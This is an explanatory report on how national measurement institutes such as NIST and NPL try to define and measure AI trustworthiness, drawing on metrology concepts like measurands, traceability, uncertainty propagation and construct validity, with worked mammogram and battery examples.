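# Defining and Measuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems as Technical Properties

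## National measurement institutes and the vocabulary of measurement

The trustworthiness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the set of qualities that would justify relying on it, among them reliability, robustness, fairness and explainability. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, and it can be misplaced. Several national measurement institutes now study trustworthiness in roughly the way they study length or temperature. They split it into properties and try to give each one a definition, a test and a stated uncertainty.

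Each country has a national measurement institute, also called a national metrology institute (metrology is the science of measurement). *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), describes the job as maintaining the national measurement standards and linking other people's measurements to the International System of Units (SI). Most of this work concerns physical quantities, and the terms the institutes now apply to AI come from physical measurement.

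### A thermometer and its chain of references

Suppose a hospital keeps vaccines in a refrigerator whose thermometer shows 5.3 °C. How far the pharmacist can rely on that number depends on a series of comparisons that began far from the hospital.

The International Temperature Scale of 1990 is at the top of the calibration chain for thermometers. It assigns temperatures to states of pure substances that a well-equipped laboratory can reproduce, such as 0.01 °C for ice, liquid water and water vapour existing together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement institute, realises the scale from about −189 °C to 962 °C in its Standard Platinum Resistance Thermometer Calibration Laboratory. The laboratory passes the scale on by calibrating platinum thermometers, whose electrical resistance varies with temperature. Further down the chain, a calibration laboratory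 puts a reference thermometer and a customer's thermometer into the same bath and compares them at several temperatures. A NIST procedure for this comparison requires a valid certificate, with uncertainties, for every standard used. The UK has the same arrangement. *LAB 11 Traceability of Temperature Measurement*, guidance from the national accreditation body, UKAS, directs owners of reference thermometers to an accredited laboratory or to NPL.

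The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which has eight member organisations, maintains the International Vocabulary of Metrology. JCGM's *2.3 measurand* defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured", which may differ from the quantity actually measured. For example, a sensor in a pharmacy refrigerator may hang in the air near the door, while the pharmacist wants the temperature of the liquid in the vials. JCGM's own example is a steel rod whose length is specified at 20 °C. In a room at 23 °C, a one-metre rod is about 0.035 mm longer, so whoever measures it there must apply a correction. According to *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, analysts therefore have to work out what they intend to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

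JCGM defines instrument calibration in two steps. The laboratory first establishes how the instrument's readings relate to the values of a standard, with the uncertainties of both. It then uses that relation to turn later readings into results. If the hospital's thermometer showed 5.3 °C in the bath when the reference gave 5.0 °C, a reading of 5.3 °C in the refrigerator becomes a result of 5.0 °C. Machine-learning researchers instead use "calibration" to mean the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often the model is right, which is called probability calibration in this report.

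No result is complete without its measurement uncertainty. JCGM's *2.26 measurement uncertainty* makes this a parameter for the "dispersion of the quantity values being attributed to a measurand", such as a standard deviation, or the half-width of an interval with a stated probability of covering the value. Some components come from the statistics of repeated readings (Type A evaluation) and the rest from other information, such as a certificate or past experience (Type B). Suppose the reference thermometer's certificate gives a standard deviation of 0.01 °C and the scatter of repeated readings contributes 0.02 °C. The display moves in steps of 0.1 °C, so it can hide an error of up to 0.05 °C either way. If all errors in that range are equally likely, their standard deviation is 0.05/√3, or about 0.029 °C. Independent components combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

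u = √(0.01² + 0.02² + 0.029²) ≈ 0.037 °C

Doubling this gives an interval of about ±0.07 °C, which has a roughly 95 per cent probability of containing the value if the errors follow a bell curve. The interval covers only the uncertainty of the correction, and drift since the calibration and the sensor's position would add to that uncertainty.

Metrologists do not fully agree on what uncertainty is. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of a January 2026 meeting, records a proposal that the vocabulary's fourth edition define uncertainty as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement" instead of as a parameter. Of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025, two-thirds favoured the change, and half said they needed more justification for it. The working group in charge kept the older, mathematical definition in the draft that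 the committee then agreed to put to a vote.

Traceability is a property of a measurement result, not of an instrument. According to JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability*, a result is traceable when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty" connects it to a reference. A note to the entry adds that such a chain does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose or that no mistakes were made. Buying a calibration from a national institute does not by itself make an organisation's results traceable, since NIST leaves other organisations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results.

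The last two terms, repeatability and reproducibility, describe how closely results agree when a measurement is repeated. JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* specifies the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short time. Reproducibility applies when the location, operators and measuring systems differ, and JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as practical, what changed and what did not. For example, a technician can assess repeatability by dipping a thermometer into a bath ten times in a morning, while assessing reproducibility might involve three laboratories calibrating the same thermometer in turn, and their results will usually differ by more. In machine learning, people often call a result reproducible when the same code gives the same number again, which in this vocabulary is closer to repeatability.

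### Why learned behaviour is hard to specify

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training changes those numbers until the program's outputs fit a set of examples called the training data. Developers hold back other examples, called the test data, and run the finished model on them to estimate how well it will perform on new cases. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. If a model correctly labels 870 of a benchmark's 1,000 images, its accuracy on that benchmark is 87 per cent.

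One sentence can completely specify a program that sorts a list of numbers: the output must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. A tester can check any output against that sentence, and a mathematician can prove that the program satisfies it for every possible input. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a model that picks out dangerous moles from photographs, which is largely why developers train such a model on examples.

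At a March 2021 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research proposed that developers check "hygiene conditions" because they cannot fully describe acceptable outputs. For example, a small change in the input should not cause a large change in the output, and the output should not depend on certain sensitive attributes. These conditions are testable but far weaker than the specification of a sorting program, since a model that gave the same answer to every input would meet both.

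Good test results can be misleading too. Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google gave the workshop the example of models that identify serious skin lesions. Developers typically train these models on images of patients who have already had surgery, and the models learn to rely heavily on the surgical scars. They then do badly on patients who still need surgery. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, they contain the same kind of scars, and the models' accuracy looks excellent.

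In the language of metrology, the developers intended to measure one quantity but measured another, as with the rod in the warm room. Physicists can correct the rod's measured length because they know how steel expands, but no comparable formula converts accuracy on patients with scars into accuracy on patients without them. The developers may not know that the scars matter. Chris Hart, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, raised two more difficulties with AI in transport: the software's behaviour may be hard to simulate in every operating situation, and it may change with experience.

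Some AI outputs may also fall outside the definition of measurement. JCGM's *2.1 measurement* excludes nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as blood group or the species of a plant. Many AI systems produce this kind of output, such as the label "malignant", and metrologists call the process examination rather than measurement. A benchmark score still qualifies as a measurement because it is a count of right answers, and the definition includes counting. The draft fourth edition covers nominal properties more fully. In November 2025, JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI, which concluded, among other things, that uncertainty is relevant to AI classification and that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

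### How the institutes came to AI

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. The agency has tested pattern-recognition software since the 1960s, when it began to evaluate automated fingerprint identification, according to *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Elham Tabassi's 2023 testimony to Congress. It later evaluated face, iris and speaker recognition. For the Text Retrieval Conference, which also came later, NIST builds large test collections that developers of search technology can share. A NIST study in 2010 estimated that without the conference US internet users would have spent 3.5 billion more hours on search engines between 1999 and 2009. NIST does not regulate, and its influence comes from other people's willingness to use its tests. However, its *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary Report*, on a meeting in June 2021, notes that statute makes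 the agency responsible for research on measuring and assessing AI.

Most of those evaluations measured accuracy. The March 2021 workshop, which NIST sponsored and the National Academies ran, covered the wider question of trustworthiness. Tabassi told the participants that NIST wanted to move from general statements of ethical principle to specific engineering requirements. Not everyone thought that all of trustworthiness could be expressed in such requirements. Tad Hirsch of Northeastern University argued that trust arises in practice rather than being an inherent attribute of a technical artefact. Hirsch's example was software that marks school essays. Once a pupil disputes a mark, the fairness of the teachers and the school board is in question along with that of the algorithm. Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University preferred to separate people's subjective trust from the engineering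 problem, which is to make systems behave as intended and to find out when they do not. Jeannette Wing of Columbia University granted that many relevant attributes might be hard to formalise as metrics, but wanted researchers to develop metrics for as many as possible. The institutes' later work is closest to Wing's position.

NIST's current projects extend beyond fingerprints to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* presents automated checks on these agents, called probes. A probe compares each claim in an agent's research report with the passage the agent cites. A language model makes this comparison, and it needs to be tested against a reference because measurement, in JCGM's account, presupposes a calibrated measuring system.

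The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and its counterparts came to AI from a long history of using data science to estimate the uncertainty of physical measurements. NPL has worked on AI mostly through collaborative projects on particular applications, including electrocardiograms, mammography, wearable sensors and pollen classification. It lists itself, NIST, Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) and the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science (KRISS) as members of the international system that keeps measurements comparable.

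National measurement institutes are easy to confuse with the AI safety or security institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. The latter mainly test the most capable AI models for serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and do not maintain measurement standards. In the UK, the AI Security Institute is part of a government department and is separate from NPL, the measurement institute. In the United States the two kinds of institute overlap, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of NIST. CAISI runs a joint initiative on standards for AI agents with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, where the agency's older AI evaluations are based.

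NPL argues that it has a role in AI because it is independent and has experience with traceability. As a public institute, it has no product to sell, so it can work with competing companies. Its staff already know how to trace a measurement from a primary standard to the point of use, and NPL proposes to do the same for the data and algorithms in an AI system. However, JCGM warns that people also use "traceability" to mean an item's history, and a record of where training data came from is only a history. Metrological traceability requires an agreed reference and an uncertainty at each link in the chain back to it. For most properties of AI systems, nobody has yet built a reference equivalent to the water cell at 0.01 °C.

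According to the position paper, measurement institutes have less money and fewer staff than the large technology firms, and their insistence on rigour makes them slow in a fast-moving field. NPL therefore thinks it unwise to compete with those firms or to deploy and maintain algorithms on a large scale. It also expects other organisations, or regulators who know the sector, to handle ongoing conformity assessment, which means checking a product against stated requirements by test, inspection or audit. Similarly, in thermometry, NPL calibrates reference instruments and others inspect the refrigerators. The division is less clear for AI because NPL also plans to sell or supply its own testing, including an on-demand service that would give confidence in specific aspects of a system.

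Another limit is expertise. NPL doubts that most measurement institutes have in-house specialists in the social and organisational effects of AI, and it recommends that they find partners. In *Do we need a new paradigm when measuring the trustworthiness of AI?*, Sundeep Bhandari, NPL's head of digital innovation, argues that the institutes must add qualitative methods to their usual quantitative ones, and may have to start from a system's effects on people and work backwards. Bhandari proposes that the institutes first agree on which characteristics they are trying to measure.

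## How trustworthiness is broken into measurable properties

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. For a system that reads mammograms, the stakeholders include patients, radiologists and the health service that pays for it. Patients want no missed cancers and radiologists want few false alarms, so someone has to write down the expectations and settle the conflicts between them before anyone can design a test. The definition also sets no minimum, so a system can count as trustworthy by verifiably meeting very low expectations. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) excludes the specification of levels of trustworthiness from its scope.

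### Three ways of dividing the concept

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; protection of privacy; fairness, which includes the management of harmful bias; explainability and interpretability; and accountability and transparency. It is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST makes validity and reliability the base of the list because it considers them necessary for trustworthiness. An AI system that misses most cancers when reading mammograms is not trustworthy, however well it protects patients' data. The list may change, as a revised version of the framework is in progress, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation,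 to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

*A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, NPL, 2024) sorts the properties into three pillars. The technical pillar contains generalisability, reliability, resilience, robustness and security. The socio-technical pillar, which covers properties that depend on both the system and how people use it, contains algorithmic fairness, autonomy, explainability, interpretability and privacy. The social pillar contains accountability, alignment with human values, beneficence, fairness and transparency. Levene and colleagues propose metrics only for the technical and socio-technical pillars. They acknowledge that the boundaries between pillars are often unclear, and NIST calls every characteristic on its own list socio-technical, including robustness.

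Fairness appears in two of NPL's pillars. In the socio-technical pillar, algorithmic fairness means that a system's outputs are free from bias and discrimination. In the social pillar, fairness also covers equitable outcomes and diversity. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team at NPL, calls the socio-technical property "bias freeness" and uses "fairness" only for the social one. NIST's definition of fairness is also broader than the absence of bias. An AI system that reads mammograms could be equally accurate for every ethnic group, and so do well on algorithmic fairness, yet be unfair in NIST's sense if women with disabilities could not use the screening service.

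A third list comes from a working group of European defence specialists. European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) has an annex of nearly 50 properties, many with definitions from ISO/IEC standards. The three organisations use the same words with different meanings:

| Word | NIST | Levene and colleagues | European Defence Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keeps its level of performance under a variety of circumstances; also called generalisability | Performs well under a wide range of conditions, such as noisy inputs; generalisability is separate | Keeps its level of performance under any circumstances |
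| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Performs consistently well in normal circumstances | Gives consistent, intended results; suggested tests include hostile inputs |
| Resilience | Withstands unexpected events, or degrades safely | Recovers from unanticipated failures or adapts to them | Recovers quickly after an incident |
| Explainability | How the system reached a decision | Why the system reached a decision | How the system arrives at an output |

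Some of these differences would change a test's result. The defence definition of robustness requires a system to keep its performance under "any" circumstances, which no system can do, while "a variety" of circumstances could mean just two. NIST and NPL also use explainability and interpretability in opposite senses. Interpretability concerns why a system made a decision in NIST's usage, and how it made the decision in NPL's.

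Even ISO/IEC has changed its definition of accountability. In 2020 it defined accountability as a property that ensures that an entity's actions "may be traced uniquely to that entity", which an engineer could test by inspecting the system's logs. The defence annex, citing a 2022 ISO/IEC standard, defines it as the state of being answerable for actions, decisions and performance. Checking that would also require looking at contracts and organisations. Levene and colleagues still recommend ISO's terminology because it is internationally recognised and because it is otherwise hard to keep usage consistent across countries.

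### From a word to a number

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to buy a system that reads mammograms and requires it to be robust. NIST, using wording from an ISO/IEC document, defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A tester can't measure this without knowing which kind of performance and which circumstances the hospitals mean.

An operational definition states what a tester must measure and under what conditions. For example, hospitals might compare AI systems that score every mammogram and flag those above a cut-off for a radiologist. A system's sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammograms it flags, and its specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammograms it does not flag. Lowering the cut-off catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, so a supplier could increase any system's sensitivity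 by accepting lower specificity. The hospitals prevent this by fixing specificity at 90 per cent and comparing systems on sensitivity alone. For the test conditions, they specify the scanner model and the amount of image noise, which is random grain that increases when the X-ray dose is low.

The hospitals decide to measure robustness as sensitivity under difficult conditions, rather than as the fall in sensitivity when noise increases. If they measured the fall, a system that found only half the cancers in every condition would get a perfect result.

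They can now define the measurand as the sensitivity, at 90 per cent specificity, of version 2.1 of the system, for women aged 50 to 70 who attend routine screening in the region, on images from scanner models A and B with twice the usual noise. They also have to define cancer, for example as a diagnosis that a biopsy confirms within a year of the mammogram. Sensitivity can vary with these conditions, so the definition has to include them, just as the length of a steel rod has to be given at a stated temperature, such as 20 °C.

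The phrase "at 90 per cent specificity" can be read in two ways. Testers can set a new cut-off for the noisy images so that specificity is 90 per cent there too, or they can keep the cut-off that gave 90 per cent on ordinary images and let specificity change. The hospitals choose a new cut-off because it makes suppliers easier to compare. A working clinic would probably keep the old one, so the test result will apply to a slightly different situation from the one patients meet.

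The next step is to choose a metric and a test procedure. The glossary of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft plan for the agency's research, defines a metric as, roughly, a mathematical function that turns a system's outputs into a number or a category. It defines a measurement as the application of a metric to a system using a measurement method, which is a formally described process. Here the metric is the fraction of women with cancer whom the system flags. The method covers everything else, including where the images come from, who confirms the diagnoses and how software adds the noise. Two laboratories using the same metric can therefore get different results if their methods differ.

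The testers collect images from 400 women with cancer and 4,000 without. They set the cut-off so that the system flags 400 of the 4,000 healthy women, and find that it also flags 328 of the 400 with cancer, a sensitivity of 82 per cent. If the 400 women are a random sample, the standard deviation of this result is:

u = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400) ≈ 0.019

Doubling it gives 82 per cent, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. The interval reflects only chance variation in which women with cancer were in the sample. Mistaken diagnoses and uncertainty in the cut-off would widen it.

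The last step is to set the acceptance threshold. NIST leaves both the choice of metrics and the precise threshold values to human judgement. If the hospitals' radiologists ask for a sensitivity of at least 80 per cent, the system's measured 82 per cent meets the threshold, but the interval of about 78 to 86 per cent extends below it. If the hospitals accept the measured value, patients bear the risk that the true sensitivity is below 80 per cent, but if they require the whole interval to lie above 80, they will sometimes reject a good system. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would require the records of about 1,500 women with cancer. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have the disease, the testers would need the records of roughly 250,000 women to find that many cases.

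*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines validation as a comparison with a user's requirement. Verification checks that developers have built the system according to its specification. A system can pass verification and fail validation, for example if the user needs it to handle noisy images but the specification never mentioned them.

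### When a precise result misses the concept

A larger sample narrows the interval but does not show that the test measures robustness. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as intelligence, which cannot be measured directly. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes that AI researchers borrow from psychology and metrology, and separates an instrument's indication, such as a raw benchmark score, from the underlying quality that an analyst infers from it. In the mammogram test, the indication is 82 per cent, and the system's robustness is an inference that needs its own evidence.

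The inference fails if the test covers too little of the concept. Adding artificial grain tests only one of the ways mammograms vary. Patients also move, radiographers position the breast differently, and manufacturers process images differently. A system that performs well on grainy images might still perform badly on blurred ones.

A measurement also fails if something irrelevant raises the score. Suppose most of the cancer images come from a specialist hospital with scanner A, and most of the healthy ones from mobile units with scanner B. A system that had only learned to tell the scanners apart would find many cancers with few false alarms, and its sensitivity could be high, with little uncertainty, even though it could not recognise a tumour.

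Suppliers can widen the gap between a system's score and the property being measured by training for the test. NIST expects researchers to measure some properties by expressing them as mathematical objectives, and notes that machine-learning systems could also learn from those objectives. This is useful if the objective captures the whole property. But if the objective covers only images with artificial grain, for example, training a system on such images will raise its score, and the system may handle blurred images no better than before.

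Some metrics are exact but have doubtful validity. For example, researchers have proposed judging how thoroughly a set of tests covers a neural network, a model made of simple connected units called neurons, by the share of neurons the tests activate. A computer can calculate this share exactly, but Levene and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that it is an effective measure of thoroughness. They prefer to judge tests by how closely the test data match the conditions in which the system will operate and how similar the data are to the training data. A test is too easy if its data are very similar to the training data, but irrelevant if they are too different.

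Testers can look for evidence of validity by measuring the same concept in another way. Suppose they rank five AI systems that read mammograms, first on images with artificial grain and then on images from an ageing scanner. If the second ranking is nearly the reverse of the first, at least one of the tests is not measuring what the hospitals mean by robustness. Following the systems after purchase would give better evidence, because it would show whether those with high scores still find cancers when conditions get worse. That takes years, and by then the supplier may have replaced the version the testers examined.

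### NIST's attempt to model trust

A radiologist's trust in an AI system that reads mammograms is measured separately from the system's trustworthiness, and it can change while the system stays the same. NIST calls the trust people place in a system "user trust", whether or not the system deserves it. Researchers can observe user trust in behaviour. Levene and colleagues cite a study of automatic parking that measured it by the distance at which drivers intervened, with a shorter distance indicating greater trust. Drivers may trust a car that parks badly, so this distance does not measure the car's trustworthiness.

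*Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a NIST draft from March, proposed a model of how much a user will trust an AI system. NIST presented the model as an equation to show what different factors contribute to the trustworthiness a user perceives. *NIST seeks to quantify user trust in AI* (2021), a summary by the privacy association IAPP, describes two scores, one for the user, including age, gender, cultural beliefs and experience of AI, and one for technical matters. The American National Standards Institute's *A Matter of Trust* (2021) lists the nine technical characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy.

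The characteristics carry different weights for different tasks. VentureBeat's *NIST's proposal to evaluate trust in AI models faces significant challenges* (2021) contrasts music recommendations, which need not be very precise, with a cancer diagnosis, where 90 per cent accuracy might be too low. Two radiologists could also reach different scores for the same system, because part of the score describes the radiologist. Such a score might help a hospital predict whether its staff will use a system, but the hospital could not treat it as a property of the system, as it could with sensitivity.

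Masooda Bashir, who studies trust in autonomous vehicles at the University of Illinois, welcomed the proposal but wanted the user's score to include mood and reflect how attitudes change as people get to know a system. Both suggestions are plausible, but they make trust harder to measure. A thermometer reading is useful because the temperature stays roughly constant during the reading, but a radiologist's trust in a system may change during the first week of use.

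Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University and coworkers gave doctors the records of roughly 2,000 patients, along with an AI system's predictions, and asked them to predict which patients would have a stroke within six months. The doctors did best when they knew the system's accuracy and confidence interval and also had an explanation of how it worked. When they received an explanation without those figures, their predictions became less accurate. Lakkaraju concluded that explanations can produce high trust even when nothing warrants it. If so, users who find a system more explainable could give it a higher trust score but make worse decisions with it.

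According to NIST, Stanton described the issue as whether human trust in AI can be measured and, if so, how to measure it accurately. The agency withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 and gave no reason in its notice. The risk framework it published later that month has no user-trust score.

### Properties without a metric

Each entry in the European Defence Agency annex has a field for metrics, but in 15 entries, including predictability, autonomy, observability, usability and causality, that field reads "None". Some of these properties look measurable. The annex defines predictability as a property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about a system's output, so a tester could ask radiologists to guess which mammograms the system will flag and count how often they are right. For others, such as sovereignty, it is hard to say what a tester would count.

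Many of the remaining entries name a metric without specifying how to measure it. The group advises using a statistical approach for bias and seeing related research for accountability. For interpretability, it lists LIME, a method that explains one output of a complex model by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour on similar inputs. A hospital using LIME would still need some way to grade the explanations.

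The annex's entry for availability is complete, with both a definition and a formula. It defines availability as being accessible and usable on demand by an authorised entity, and calculates it as the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to recovery. A mammogram reader that on average runs for 990 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to restore has an availability of 99 per cent, which anyone with the maintenance log can check.

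Adel and colleagues give two reasons why properties such as explainability are harder to quantify than accuracy and performance, which have widely agreed metrics. Researchers have had less time to agree on tests for the newer properties. More importantly, these properties depend on the user's background knowledge, so one clinician may find an explanation sound while another finds the same explanation unacceptable. More research could remedy the shortage of tests but would not make the clinicians agree, so a measurand for explainability has to specify who receives the explanation, just as the measurand for robustness specifies the scanner.

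### One quantity or several

In its 2021 plan, NIST described trustworthiness as made up of components whose relative importance changes with the context, and doubted that anyone could develop a single meaningful metric for all of AI. NIST also says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests scoring a system by its worst property. That would require comparing properties that have no common unit. For a mammogram reader, someone would have to decide whether a sensitivity of 82 per cent is weaker than a recovery time of four hours.

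Numbers can carry different amounts of information, so putting every property on a scale from 0 to 100 does not solve the problem. Perrier applies a standard classification of scales to AI. A nominal scale only names categories, such as types of model. An ordinal scale ranks entries, as a leaderboard does, without showing how far apart they are. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as energy use in kilowatt-hours, has a true zero, so 20 is twice as much as 10.

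Averages can mislead on an ordinal scale. Suppose two radiologists rate two systems' explanations from 1 to 5. System A gets 2 and 5, which average 3.5, and system B gets 4 and 4, which average 4, so B appears better. But if the ratings express only an order, the top grade could just as well be numbered 10. System A's average would then be 6, and A would appear better, although neither radiologist has changed their mind.

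Even when each property is measured on a good scale, there may be no single ranking of the systems. Suppose system A finds 86 per cent of cancers in noisy images and takes four hours to recover from a failure, while system B finds 82 per cent and recovers in one hour. Perrier points out that a single scale of capability may not exist when one system is better at some tasks and worse at others, and the same applies to these two systems. A buyer can rank them by weighting the properties, but must then decide how many percentage points of sensitivity an hour of recovery time is worth. A hospital with radiologists on hand to take over will choose a different number from one without them. A weighted total can also count much the same weakness twice if the definitions overlap. The defence annex, for example, includes resistance to hostile inputs in its reliability tests and simulated attacks in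 its robustness tests.

Improving one property can damage another. For example, NIST notes that some techniques for protecting privacy reduce accuracy when data are scarce. A hospital can measure how much accuracy it would lose for a given gain in privacy, but whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends, according to NIST, on the values involved.

Trustworthiness is therefore better treated as a profile of several quantities, each with its own measurand, uncertainty and threshold. A buyer who needs a yes or no can require a system to pass every threshold. This rule puts NIST's remark about the weakest characteristic into practice, since extra sensitivity cannot make up for a failure on privacy, and it requires no common unit. However, it does not rank the systems that pass, and it may be that none do. Levene and colleagues warn that developers cannot assume one system will satisfy all the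 relevant principles together.

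## The uncertainty of a single AI output

A sensitivity of 82 per cent describes how an AI system performs on hundreds of mammograms. A radiologist examining one patient needs to know how uncertain the system's output is for that patient's images, which may be much easier or harder to read than average. Metrologists have a standard procedure for stating the uncertainty of a single result, and NPL and its partners are trying to extend it to AI models.

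### How the GUM treats a result

The procedure comes from the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), a set of documents that eight international organisations publish jointly. More than 11,000 accredited calibration laboratories must comply with the GUM when they state an uncertainty on a certificate, according to *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues, 2024).

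Laboratories often calculate the measurand from other quantities that are easier to measure. The formula they use is the measurement model, y = f(x₁, …, x_N). For example, a heater with resistance R at voltage V uses power P = V²/R, which is 2.0 W at 10 V and 50 Ω.

The voltage and the resistance each have an uncertainty, and the law of propagation of uncertainty carries both through to the power. Each input has a sensitivity coefficient c, the amount by which the result changes when that input changes by one unit. In calculus this is the partial derivative of f with respect to the input. If the inputs are independent, then

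u²(y) = c₁²u²(x₁) + … + c_N²u²(x_N)

Suppose the standard uncertainties are 0.05 V and 0.5 Ω. Near 10 V, the power rises by 0.4 W per volt, so the voltage contributes 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 W. The power falls by 0.04 W per ohm, so the resistance also contributes 0.02 W. The combined uncertainty is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028 W. If the inputs' errors are related, for example because a laboratory calibrated both instruments against the same faulty standard, the formula needs an extra term for each pair of related inputs.

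Laboratories usually report an expanded uncertainty, U = k·u(y), where k is the coverage factor. With k = 2, which gives a probability of about 95 per cent for a bell curve, the heater's power is 2.00 W, plus or minus 0.06 W.

The law treats f as a straight line over the range of the uncertainty. A companion to the GUM provides a Monte Carlo method for strongly curved models, according to NPL's *Data science for the SI*. Suppose a voltmeter reads 0 V with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 V. The slope of V²/R is zero there, so the law gives the power no uncertainty, even though any nonzero voltage would heat the heater. In the Monte Carlo method, a computer draws perhaps 100,000 voltages from a bell curve around zero and calculates the power for each. The results average about 0.005 W, with a standard deviation of about 0.007 W. An analyst can read an interval directly from the sorted results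 without assuming that they follow a bell curve.

Both methods take f as given. *VNA-Only Calibration of Waveguide Thermistor Mounts* (2026), a paper on microwave power sensors, acknowledges this limit by describing its expanded uncertainty as the uncertainty of the result given the model. It tests the model separately by comparison with reference values. For four of the sensors, the reference values had an expanded uncertainty of 2 per cent, so the comparison could not reveal faults in the model much smaller than that.

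### When the model is learned from data

In NPL's approach, a machine-learning model takes the place of f. Unlike V²/R, which is derived from theory, the model is learned from examples, so it is itself a source of uncertainty. Training a neural network on different examples, or just from a different random starting point, would have produced a different network.

Suppose a neural network estimates the temperature at the core of a battery cell from a few readings, one of which is the cell's surface temperature. For one cell it gives 59.2 °C, and three independent contributions make this estimate uncertain:

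- The surface thermometer has a standard uncertainty of 0.15 °C. The estimate changes by 2.0 °C for each degree at the surface, so this contributes 0.30 °C.
- The developers have trained five networks from different starting points. For this cell the networks give 58.6, 59.0, 59.2, 59.4 and 59.8 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.40 °C.
- Cells with identical readings still differ slightly at the core, because the readings do not capture everything that affects it. This residual noise has a standard deviation of 0.20 °C.

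The combined and expanded uncertainties are

u = √(0.30² + 0.40² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.54 °C

U = 2 × 0.54 ≈ 1.08 °C

Many machine-learning methods estimate only the noise, which here would give an expanded uncertainty of 0.40 °C. If the operator has to shut the battery down at 60 °C, the noise-only interval (58.8 to 59.6 °C) lies entirely below the limit, while the full interval (58.1 to 60.3 °C) includes it. If 0.54 °C is the correct combined uncertainty, the noise-only interval will contain the true temperature only about 54 per cent of the time, not the 95 per cent the operator expects.

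Levene and Wooldridge's *Uncertainty quantification in trustworthy AI* describes the same situation in medicine. When an interval includes the threshold for a diagnosis, the doctor can say that the diagnosis is uncertain and ask for a second opinion instead of answering yes or no.

The calculation is correct only if the contributions do not overlap. If the developers had trained the network on equally noisy surface readings, the scatter it learned would already include the thermometer's errors, and adding 0.30 °C would count them twice. The contributions must also be independent. If the thermometer's error and the model's error always went in the same direction, they would add to 0.70 °C, and the combined uncertainty would be 0.73 °C.

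Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model. In the battery example, the 0.40 °C is epistemic and the rest is aleatoric. More training data could reduce the 0.40 °C but would not improve the surface thermometer. A better thermometer would reduce the 0.30 °C, so aleatoric uncertainty, which is often described as irreducible, is irreducible only for given equipment. The two kinds are also hard to separate in practice. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) notes that popular methods produce strongly correlated estimates of the two, which is unrealistic.

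### NPL's seven requirements

In *Uncertainty evaluation for machine learning*, Thompson, Jagan and colleagues (2021) tested three methods on regression problems, in which a model estimates a number. They used these tests to list the requirements a method must meet for metrologists to accept it. Adel and colleagues arrange the seven requirements as a pyramid, with the trustworthiness of the model itself at the base.

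The model must first be free of bias, meaning that it is flexible enough to fit the real relationship. Suppose the core temperature rises faster and faster as the current increases, but the developers fit five straight lines. The lines will agree closely, which will make the uncertainty look small, but they will all be wrong at high currents. The GUM similarly requires analysts to correct for every significant systematic effect they recognise. Adel and colleagues accept that some bias is unavoidable, because a model can generalise only if its developers rule out some relationships in advance.

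The second requirement is generalisability, because too much flexibility causes the opposite problem. A large network can memorise its training cells and make almost no errors on them, so an uncertainty based on those errors would be far too small for a new cell.

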